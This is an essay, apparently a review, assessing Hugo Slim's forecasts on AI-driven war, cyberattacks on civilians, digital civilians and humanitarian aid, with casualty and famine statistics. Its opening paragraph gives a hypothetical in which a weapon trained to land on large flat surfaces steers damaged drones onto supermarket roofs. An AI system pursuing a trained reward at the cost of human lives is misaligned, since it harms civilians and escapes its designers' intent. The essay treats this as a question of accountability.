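If the machine learned what to do in training, investigators may find no rule that sent it to the supermarket. Engineers might have rewarded it for landing on large level surfaces, and a supermarket has a big flat roof. Every damaged machine of that type would then head for supermarkets, though nobody decided that shoppers should die. Cullen (2026), in *Rules of engagement*, a review essay on military AI, argues that the settings on autonomous weapons result from the choices of human designers and users. That is plainly true of a weight someone typed in, but whether it is true of a learned habit depends on whether anyone could have discovered the habit by testing. Investigators would do better to consider that than to ask, as Slim does, whether the machine should share the liability.

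Slim's example leaves out the hardest part of the job, because a soldier often has to work out who is a target and then whether to fire. His warbot has identified both buildings and has no reason to hit either. Drone Wars UK's review of *Army of None*, by the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre, retells a case from Afghanistan in 2004. A girl of five or six, herding a couple of goats, circled Scharre's team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. Scharre reads the laws of war as allowing the soldiers to shoot her. A machine that followed those laws to the letter could have fired, but most people would not want it to.

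Slim's dilemma also leaves out the planning before launch. The duty of precaution would have required the commander to ask whether the machine needed to fly over a shopping street, and where it should come down if the enemy hit it. A field outside town would do. The example allows only two places to crash, which makes a failure of planning look like a tragic choice by a machine.

In February 2026, the United States bombed a school in Iran and killed nearly 200 adults and children. Cullen thinks the AI targeting may well have worked as intended, because American forces were willing to risk many civilians to hit an important military target. She adds that, according to recent reports, the intelligence databases may have been out of date. In either case, the people to question are those who accepted the risk or failed to update the records.

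### How reviewers received the book

Green liked the part on warfare best. He called Slim's forecast "seriously scary" and admired his grasp of strategy. He thought this might owe something to Slim's father, who commanded the SAS, the British special forces regiment, and his grandfather, who led the British campaign in Burma in the Second World War. Green found the part on civilians the weakest. He thought it focused on civilians and aid agencies and said little about politics, public authority, faith organisations, diasporas or the violence that civilians themselves lead. This gap is odd, given how seriously Slim once took a rebel's question about what a civilian is. It also affects the forecast, because Slim expects ordinary people to join in wars through their phones, and some of them will be helping to kill.

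The publisher's page for Slim quotes a review in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, which calls the book "brilliantly written" and its summaries of contemporary warfare helpful. The reviewer also found the warning about big war somewhat prescient, but expected many of the journal's readers to know the moral problems of AI already. This seems fair, since someone who had followed the UN talks on autonomous weapons would learn little about these weapons from Slim. His contribution was to include them in a forecast about great powers.

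Kai Ambos, a specialist in international criminal law, was less enthusiastic in his review, *Humanizing Warfare as a Project of Power Politics and Colonial Exclusion* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). He was somewhat surprised by Slim's claim that war in this century had not yet been as horrendous as in the last, given the wars in Afghanistan, Syria, Yemen, Ethiopia and Ukraine. He pointed out that Slim had finished the manuscript before the invasion of Ukraine. He summarised the pages on AI in a few lines without disputing them.

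Some of these reviewers were on good terms with Slim. Green had just had breakfast with him and was about to run a workshop with him in Nairobi. Slim had praised van Dijk's book in Just Security ten days before van Dijk's review of Slim's appeared there. Their praise may still be deserved, but none of the reviewers challenged the argument about AI much.

### Two weeks before the invasion

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, two weeks after Slim's blog post and two days after the book's launch in Oxford. Slim deserves only some credit for the timing, because Foulkes had already mentioned repeated American warnings that Russian tanks could roll into Ukraine. Slim made the more general claim that the age of militarily small wars was ending, and two large state armies then fought each other for more than four years.

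The war in Ukraine, however, is not a big war by Slim's own definition, because only one of the two armies belongs to a great power and Western states have armed Ukraine instead of fighting Russia themselves. Slim had listed this kind of indirect support among the features of the small wars. The scale of the fighting supports his argument, but the direct clash between great powers that he warned of had not happened by late 2026.

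Slim was right that computers would matter more. Schwarz (2025) writes in *On the new demise of ethics* that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza have accelerated the development and rollout of military AI, and that reports of autonomous weapons in the field are starting to multiply. The strike in Zaporizhzhia has since added to those reports. Gaza fits Slim's forecast less well, because a strong state fought an armed group there in a small territory, the sort of asymmetric war he thought great powers were leaving behind. AI has spread through both kinds of war, partly because it is cheap. Armies of smaller powers can also buy minicomputers like those in the Zaporizhzhia drones, so Slim's heading "Prepare for AI-based big war" ties the technology too closely to the largest states.

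Software that advised commanders, which was part of Slim's forecast, already existed when he wrote about it. Cullen's essay reviews a book by the journalist Katrina Manson about Project Maven, an American military programme that developed AI targeting tools, mainly between 2016 and 2021. Its leader, Colonel Drew Cukor, wanted AI in war only if people made the final decisions about targets and the laws of war applied to it as to any other method. By 2026, those conditions seemed "almost quaint" to Cullen.

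Computerised war has not replaced industrial war either. Cullen reports that Ukraine and five other European states have left the 1997 treaty against landmines or announced that they intend to. These states point out that Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines in Ukraine. Armies have added cheap software to a war that they also fight with very old weapons such as mines, which need no computer, so Slim's picture of one age giving way to another is too neat. His forecast about outer space runs to 2032, so it is too early to judge it.

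### Why the law lags

Slim predicted that ethics and law would be "playing catch-up" because AI weapons act so fast and states develop them in secret. The prediction has come true, but his reasons explain only part of the lag. The speed of these weapons makes rules hard to apply in battle, but it doesn't stop diplomats from writing them. And although states keep their designs secret, they have been arguing openly about autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

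Cullen's evidence suggests that the strongest states do not want new rules. Campaigners have long proposed a standard of "meaningful human control", which would require that people have accurate information and a real chance to intervene, and that someone can be held accountable. In their submissions to a UN report published in 2025, the United States, China and Russia all declined to advocate new regulation based on this standard. Many governments say that existing law is enough.

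States agreed to Dunant's convention within two years of his book, but it required them to protect the wounded, not to disarm. Campaigners now ask armies to give up weapons they expect to need, which is a much harder request.

Slim knows that more law is not always the answer. One of his ten traits is "hyperlegal warfare", by which he means that there are more laws of war than ever, but few people besides specialist lawyers understand them and enforcement is weak. A treaty on AI weapons would have the same problems. Some states are also moving away from existing law. Besides the withdrawals from the landmine treaty, Cullen cites the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who has rejected rules of engagement based on international law in favour of a "warrior" culture. She thinks a few red lines may be the best one can expect for now, for instance against uses of AI in which human decision-making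 is obviously absent. Such a rule might have covered the drone in Zaporizhzhia, but only if Russia had accepted it.

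## What does digital war do to civilians and to those who aid them?

The second half of Slim's November 2019 article for Astro Awani is about cyber warfare, in which one side breaks into the other's computers and plants software to pause, repurpose or destroy them. He thinks the problems of autonomy, judgement and speed arise here too, and he adds three that affect civilians more directly.

### Switching off a society

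Hospitals, waterworks, banks, schools and phone networks all depend on computers. An enemy who can reach those computers can hurt far more people than one who has to bomb each building, so Slim says modern societies have a very broad "attack surface". He fears that a single pinpoint attack could "switch off" a whole society in seconds. This is probably exaggerated, because a country's hospitals and banks do not all run on one system, though many of them share a power supply.

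Slim writes that an army with enough data about individuals could also watch millions of them at once and use AI to decide whom to detain, conscript or deport. Governments mostly conscript their own people, so the danger comes from a civilian's own government as well as the enemy.

Suppose an occupying army uses software to screen a million people, 1,000 of whom are fighters in hiding, and the software classifies 99% of both fighters and civilians correctly. It finds 990 of the fighters but also flags 1% of the 999,000 civilians, which is 9,990 people. About ten in every eleven people on the arrest list are therefore civilians. A human investigator may well make mistakes more often, but cannot screen a million people in an afternoon.

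Slim's third problem is anonymity. Victims of cyberattacks often cannot tell who attacked them, and those who can may keep quiet because naming the attacker could reveal their own position in the network. Without a known attacker, there is nobody to shame, deter or hold to account. In 2020 Slim told the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs that this may well require new legal norms, with rules on attribution that make clear "this was an attack by me". He said that without such rules, commanders' responsibilities "can evaporate".

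The idea has a loose precedent in the laws of war, which already require soldiers to distinguish themselves from civilians, usually by wearing a uniform. But a uniform also helps its wearer, who can claim the rights of a prisoner of war if captured, whereas a hacker in a distant office gains nothing by identifying himself. ELAC's summary of Slim's project lists cybercrime and election tampering among the often deniable methods that great powers now prefer to open war. States that choose a method for its deniability are very unlikely to agree to admit using it. Rules that helped victims share evidence and name attackers would have better prospects, because they would not depend on the attacker's honesty.

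In the same interview, Slim said more hopefully that although blacking out an entire city would be disproportionate and indiscriminate, cyberattacks can sometimes respect the Geneva Conventions better than other attacks because they may be more precise. He could be right about some targets. If an army wants to silence a radar station beside a block of flats, malware may do it without damaging the flats. But an attack that hits only the intended computer can still have very wide effects, which is what Slim feared when he wrote of "maximum effect from minimal strike". If the attackers disable a substation that powers both the radar and a hospital, they endanger the patients however accurate the attack is. His claim therefore holds best for systems that only the army uses. For any other system, precaution would require the attackers to find out who depends on it before they attack.

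### The digital civilian

*Solferino 21* calls a person affected by these attacks a "digital civilian". According to ELAC's project page *Civilian experience of war*, governments and aid agencies hold people's "digital bodies" as data, and people rely on their phones to keep in touch with family, work and receive aid. The phones also expose them to false information and hatred, and sometimes reveal their location to someone who wants to hurt them. Slim warned in 2022 that an enemy could hack anyone online and that people could be "individually picked off".

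The share of civilians who live digital lives varies from war to war. The ELAC page cites figures from 2021, when 59.5 per cent of people in the world used the internet, but only 26.6 per cent did in Yemen and 19 per cent in Ethiopia. Mobile phones were more common, at 60.4 per cent in Yemen and 41 per cent in Ethiopia, and even a basic phone can reveal roughly where its owner is. Still, most civilians in two of the worst wars of that time were not online, so the idea of the digital civilian was still mostly a prediction.

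Slim also sees civilians as participants in war, not only as its victims. In Dunant's day, picnic parties watched battles from the hills. Billions of people now follow wars on their phones, and many join in by recording them or by choosing what to like and share. Slim does not assume that they want peace. The ELAC page cites research by the political scientist Benjamin Valentino showing that civilians who feel more threatened usually become more willing to accept extreme force, including against enemy civilians. It adds that public support for restraint may not last if the stakes rise.

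The ICRC's own account, *The shifting battlefield* (Stewart, 2025), describes phone users who knowingly collect intelligence and send it to an army, and others whose devices armies use to locate, track and categorise them without their knowledge. Armies can also harvest call logs, app data and locations and run them through AI systems. People may then become targets because of what their devices seem to reveal about them, whatever they have done.

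Civilians lose their legal protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. A woman who photographs a column of tanks and sends the picture to her country's army through an app may well lose her protection while she does it. Her neighbour might take the same picture from the next balcony and send it to his sister. If the enemy's software registers only that two phones near the column each sent an image, it cannot distinguish between the two people, and the neighbour is in danger because of what she did.

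Companies have the same problem on a larger scale. Armies use commercial satellites, data centres and telephone networks to store and translate intercepted messages and to command their forces. Stewart points out that this infrastructure may become a lawful target, even though civilians also rely on it. He is also uneasy about "total defence", some states' policy of preparing their whole society to help resist an invasion, because involving civilians in logistics or gathering information exposes them to harm. The ICRC has become concerned enough to draft a report with the lawyer Marco Roscini on civilians who take part in cyber operations and other digital activities in war, which the University of Westminster (2025) announced that November.

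Slim concentrates on what an enemy can do to civilians through their phones. Stewart adds that some civilians use their phones in ways that make all the others harder to protect. This matters a lot for Slim's views about resistance.

### Relief that takes sides

Slim's 2022 paper for the Humanitarian Practice Network begins with Ukraine and Myanmar, where resistance groups were organising rescue and relief while struggling for victory. "They are not neutral but they are humanitarian", he writes, adding that in many places they reach people faster and better than neutral agencies do. He accuses the international agencies in Ukraine of trying to colonise this work instead of enabling it. He wants policy and law to formally recognise partisan relief workers, as the laws of war recognise partisan fighters.

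That comparison could hurt the people he wants to help. A partisan fighter who meets the legal conditions gains the right to fight and to be treated as a prisoner of war if captured, but the enemy may attack him at almost any time. A civilian who hands out bread keeps her protection from attack, whatever she thinks of the government. She needs recognition and money from donors much more than a legal status modelled on a fighter's.

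Kamal (2023) supports Slim in *Beyond the ‘Egosystem’*, arguing that resistance humanitarians in Myanmar have the population's acceptance, access to them, and data that reflect conditions on the ground. She wants traditional agencies to rethink their methods. Critical Legal Thinking's *‘A few not too troublesome restrictions’* (2022) raises a pacifist objection, discussing Slim among others who expect aid organisations to move towards solidarity with one side. It warns that solidarity may make it seem normal for civilians to take part in militarism. It therefore argues that humanitarians who embrace solidarity should also embrace non-violence.

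The worry is sound, but the remedy goes too far because it would exclude most of the Ukrainian volunteers Slim admires, who want their army to win. A narrower rule would do more good. A relief group can openly support the resistance but refuse to pass on military information, and avoid arranging food deliveries on the phones and chat groups that people use to report enemy positions. This won't satisfy a suspicious soldier at a checkpoint, but it lets the group's members answer truthfully when he asks to see the phone.

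### Do civilians suffer less than they did?

Slim believes civilians have suffered much less in this century than in the last, and he says so more bluntly than most people in his profession. In his 2022 post he rejected the claim that civilians are suffering "more than ever". He compared the 18,747 civilian casualties of explosive weapons in urban areas worldwide in 2020 with the 45,000 people killed in one night of bombing in Hamburg in 1943.

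These figures measure different things. The first comes from *Explosive Violence Monitor 2020* by the British charity Action on Armed Violence, which counted 18,747 people killed or injured, both fighters and civilians, in towns and in the countryside. Only 11,056 of them were civilians, and about 9,800 of those were in populated areas. The Hamburg figure includes only the dead. Correcting Slim's description therefore sharpens the contrast, which suggests that he was careless rather than distorting the evidence.

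His argument has other problems. The charity relies on reports in English-language media, so it misses many casualties. He also chose an unusual year. Airwars' *Annual report for 2020* found that locally reported civilian deaths from explosive weapons, in the conflicts it tracks, had fallen by two thirds since 2019, possibly because of the pandemic. But *Organized violence 1989–2020, with a special emphasis on Syria* shows that total deaths, including fighters, rose from 76,300 in 2019 to more than 80,100 in 2020.

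In the newest count from the series Slim used, Action on Armed Violence (2026) recorded 49,814 people killed or injured by explosive weapons in 2025, the second-highest total since 2010. Of these, 45,362 were civilians, about four times as many as in 2020. Civilians' share of all casualties rose from 59 to 91 per cent over the same period.

Even so, Slim's comparison with the Second World War holds, though he was too optimistic about the trend. Humanity & Inclusion reports that the Explosive Weapons Monitor, which uses different data and can't be combined with those totals, recorded about 22,600 civilian deaths in 2025, down from 28,600 in 2024. The 2025 figure covers at least 65 countries and territories, yet it is half of Slim's figure for one night in Hamburg in 1943. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* says civilians face "more danger than ever", almost the phrase Slim dislikes,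 but its figure of more than 56,000 violent incidents against civilians in 2025 is a record only for the past five years.

He was less accurate on famine. He wrote in 2022 that this century had seen only one wartime famine, in Somalia in 2011, which killed around 244,000 people. But South Sudan's government and UN agencies had declared a famine in two counties in February 2017, during a civil war. The ELAC page's wording, "one major wartime famine", is safer, because the 2017 famine was small and lasted only a few months. Famine has since been identified under the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the system that UN agencies and others use to grade hunger, in the Zamzam camp in Darfur in August 2024 and in and around Gaza City in August 2025.

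Two declarations of famine do not show that hunger is as deadly as it was in the 1970s or 1980s. A declaration is based on rates in one place, which may be a single camp, whereas people usually remember the famines of the twentieth century by their total dead. The IPC's thresholds for famine are that a fifth of households in an area face an extreme lack of food, 30 per cent of children suffer from acute malnutrition, and two people in every 10,000 die each day. In a camp of half a million people, that death rate would mean 100 deaths a day.

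Wartime famine has not gone away. In May 2026 nearly 19.5 million people in Sudan, two in every five, faced crisis levels of hunger or worse, according to WFP's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026). In an October alert carried by allAfrica (2026), the IPC warned of a growing risk of famine in Darfur and Kordofan, which it blamed on war, displacement, drought and a shortage of aid money.

Deaths from hunger and disease matter to this argument because explosions cause only part of the harm. The ELAC page cites an estimate that these indirect deaths are typically double the violent ones. Its own example fits that estimate poorly. The war in South Sudan caused some 383,000 deaths between 2013 and 2018, of which about 190,000 were violent, so the numbers of indirect and violent deaths were roughly equal. Displacement is far more common than either kind of death. In Yemen, according to the page, 333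 people had fled their homes for each civilian killed violently.

None of these series was designed to measure digital harm. If hackers cut the power to a dialysis ward, the patients who die do not appear in a count of deaths from explosive weapons, and an investigator might never connect their deaths with the war. So the figures cannot be used to test Slim's warning about cyberattacks.

### Closeness at a distance

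Slim is more optimistic about digital tools in aid work. He told the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs that drones already surveyed dangerous ground and carried blood, and would soon carry larger loads and "leap-frog" bad roads. The ICRC was also using digital technology to find missing people, partly by circulating photographs of people looking for their relatives.

The interviewer asked whether all this would make aid workers lose the trust that comes from human contact. Slim agreed that they had become too remote, living in fortified compounds, a habit that critics call "bunkerization". But he denied that contact through a phone is less human, saying that he feels close to his own children on WhatsApp when they are hundreds of miles away. This is his idea of "digital proximity". He added that the ICRC would always combine it with meeting people in person.

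Slim's WhatsApp example supports his point less than he suggests. His children already know and trust him, but a displaced family in Yemen has no such history with an agency that texts them, and may have good reason to wonder who is really writing. Digital contact probably works best the way he describes the ICRC using it, to tell people that a clinic has reopened or to keep up a relationship that began face to face.

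In January 2022, the ICRC disclosed that hackers had broken into servers holding data on more than 515,000 people. Many of them were missing people and their families, the group Slim had used to show what digital aid could do. The ICRC said at the time that it could not determine who was responsible, so the attack also illustrates his point about anonymity. The following month, the ICRC opened its first "delegation in cyberspace", according to ELAC's *Humanitarian aid past and present*.

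In *Lost in digital translation?*, Pierrick Devidal (2024), a policy adviser at the ICRC, warns against easy enthusiasm for digital tools in aid work. He accepts that they have made aid faster and cheaper, and that telemedicine can bring expert advice to wounded people specialists cannot reach. But others can use the data that agencies collect to watch and persecute the people it describes. Biased software and poor connections may exclude those who live off the grid. Agencies have also spent millions of euros on innovation that they could have spent on saving lives. He thinks they often adopt technology to keep up with competitors and consider their principles afterwards.

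Slim holds that the moral value of a technology depends on its use, but Devidal insists that technology is not neutral. He wants aid workers to ask what it does *to* humanitarian action as well as what it does *for* it. Independence is the clearest example. An agency that owns all its trucks still depends on an outside company if it keeps its records in a commercial data centre, and if one of the armies is also a customer, the other side may doubt the agency's neutrality. The aid workers' good intentions don't change that, so judging a technology only by how they use it overlooks who else controls or uses it.

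AI makes the choice more pressing. In the opinion column *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?*, Kapila (2026), a former UN humanitarian coordinator in Sudan, argues that AI can make aid delivery more efficient but that nobody can code it to make moral choices. Efficiency and moral choice are harder to separate in practice. An agency with food for 1,000 families and a list of 1,500 may use a program only to rank them by need. If the program infers need from phone records, a family without a phone may be left out of the ranking, and the agency will have made a moral choice without noticing.

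### Simpler aid, run nearer home

Slim's main proposal for aid concerns how it is organised and has little to do with technology. In his 2022 post, he complains that a "premier league of superagencies" dominates the work, and that aid has become too complicated because Western humanitarians want to right every wrong. He wants international agencies to stop serving long lists of individuals and invest in national and local organisations instead. These would provide simpler aid, such as cash, and support the schools, clinics and power supplies that people already use. He thinks only this would be cheap enough to work in a big war or a climate emergency.

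A reader asked under the post whether local systems would also neglect marginalised people. The respondent, apparently Slim, conceded the point. He said the likely risks included group bias and a habit of covering as many people as possible at the expense of individual needs, and he called for oversight to correct both. He also argued that the present system has its own biases, and that money spent on specialists who study diverse needs does not reach other people who are going without. That is a fair defence, although overseeing hundreds of local groups would bring back some of the bureaucracy Slim wants to cut.

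Slim's two sets of ideas fit together less well than he suggests. Cash grew from one per cent of humanitarian aid in 2004 to 18 per cent in 2019, according to the ELAC page, and much of it now arrives by phone. This is simple for the recipient, but it needs a working bank, a phone network and electricity, which Slim expects an enemy to attack first. Sacks of flour are expensive to move, but people can receive them without a phone signal. Agencies that follow his advice to prepare for big war should therefore keep some warehouses and trucks, and the national volunteers he favours would be well placed to run them.

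National organisations are also subject to their own governments. Slim rightly complains that aid agencies overlook men and boys, but an army short of recruits would want a register of displaced men with their ages and phone numbers. A local Red Cross branch may find it harder than a foreign agency to refuse when its own government asks for the list, so it is often safest not to collect ages at all.
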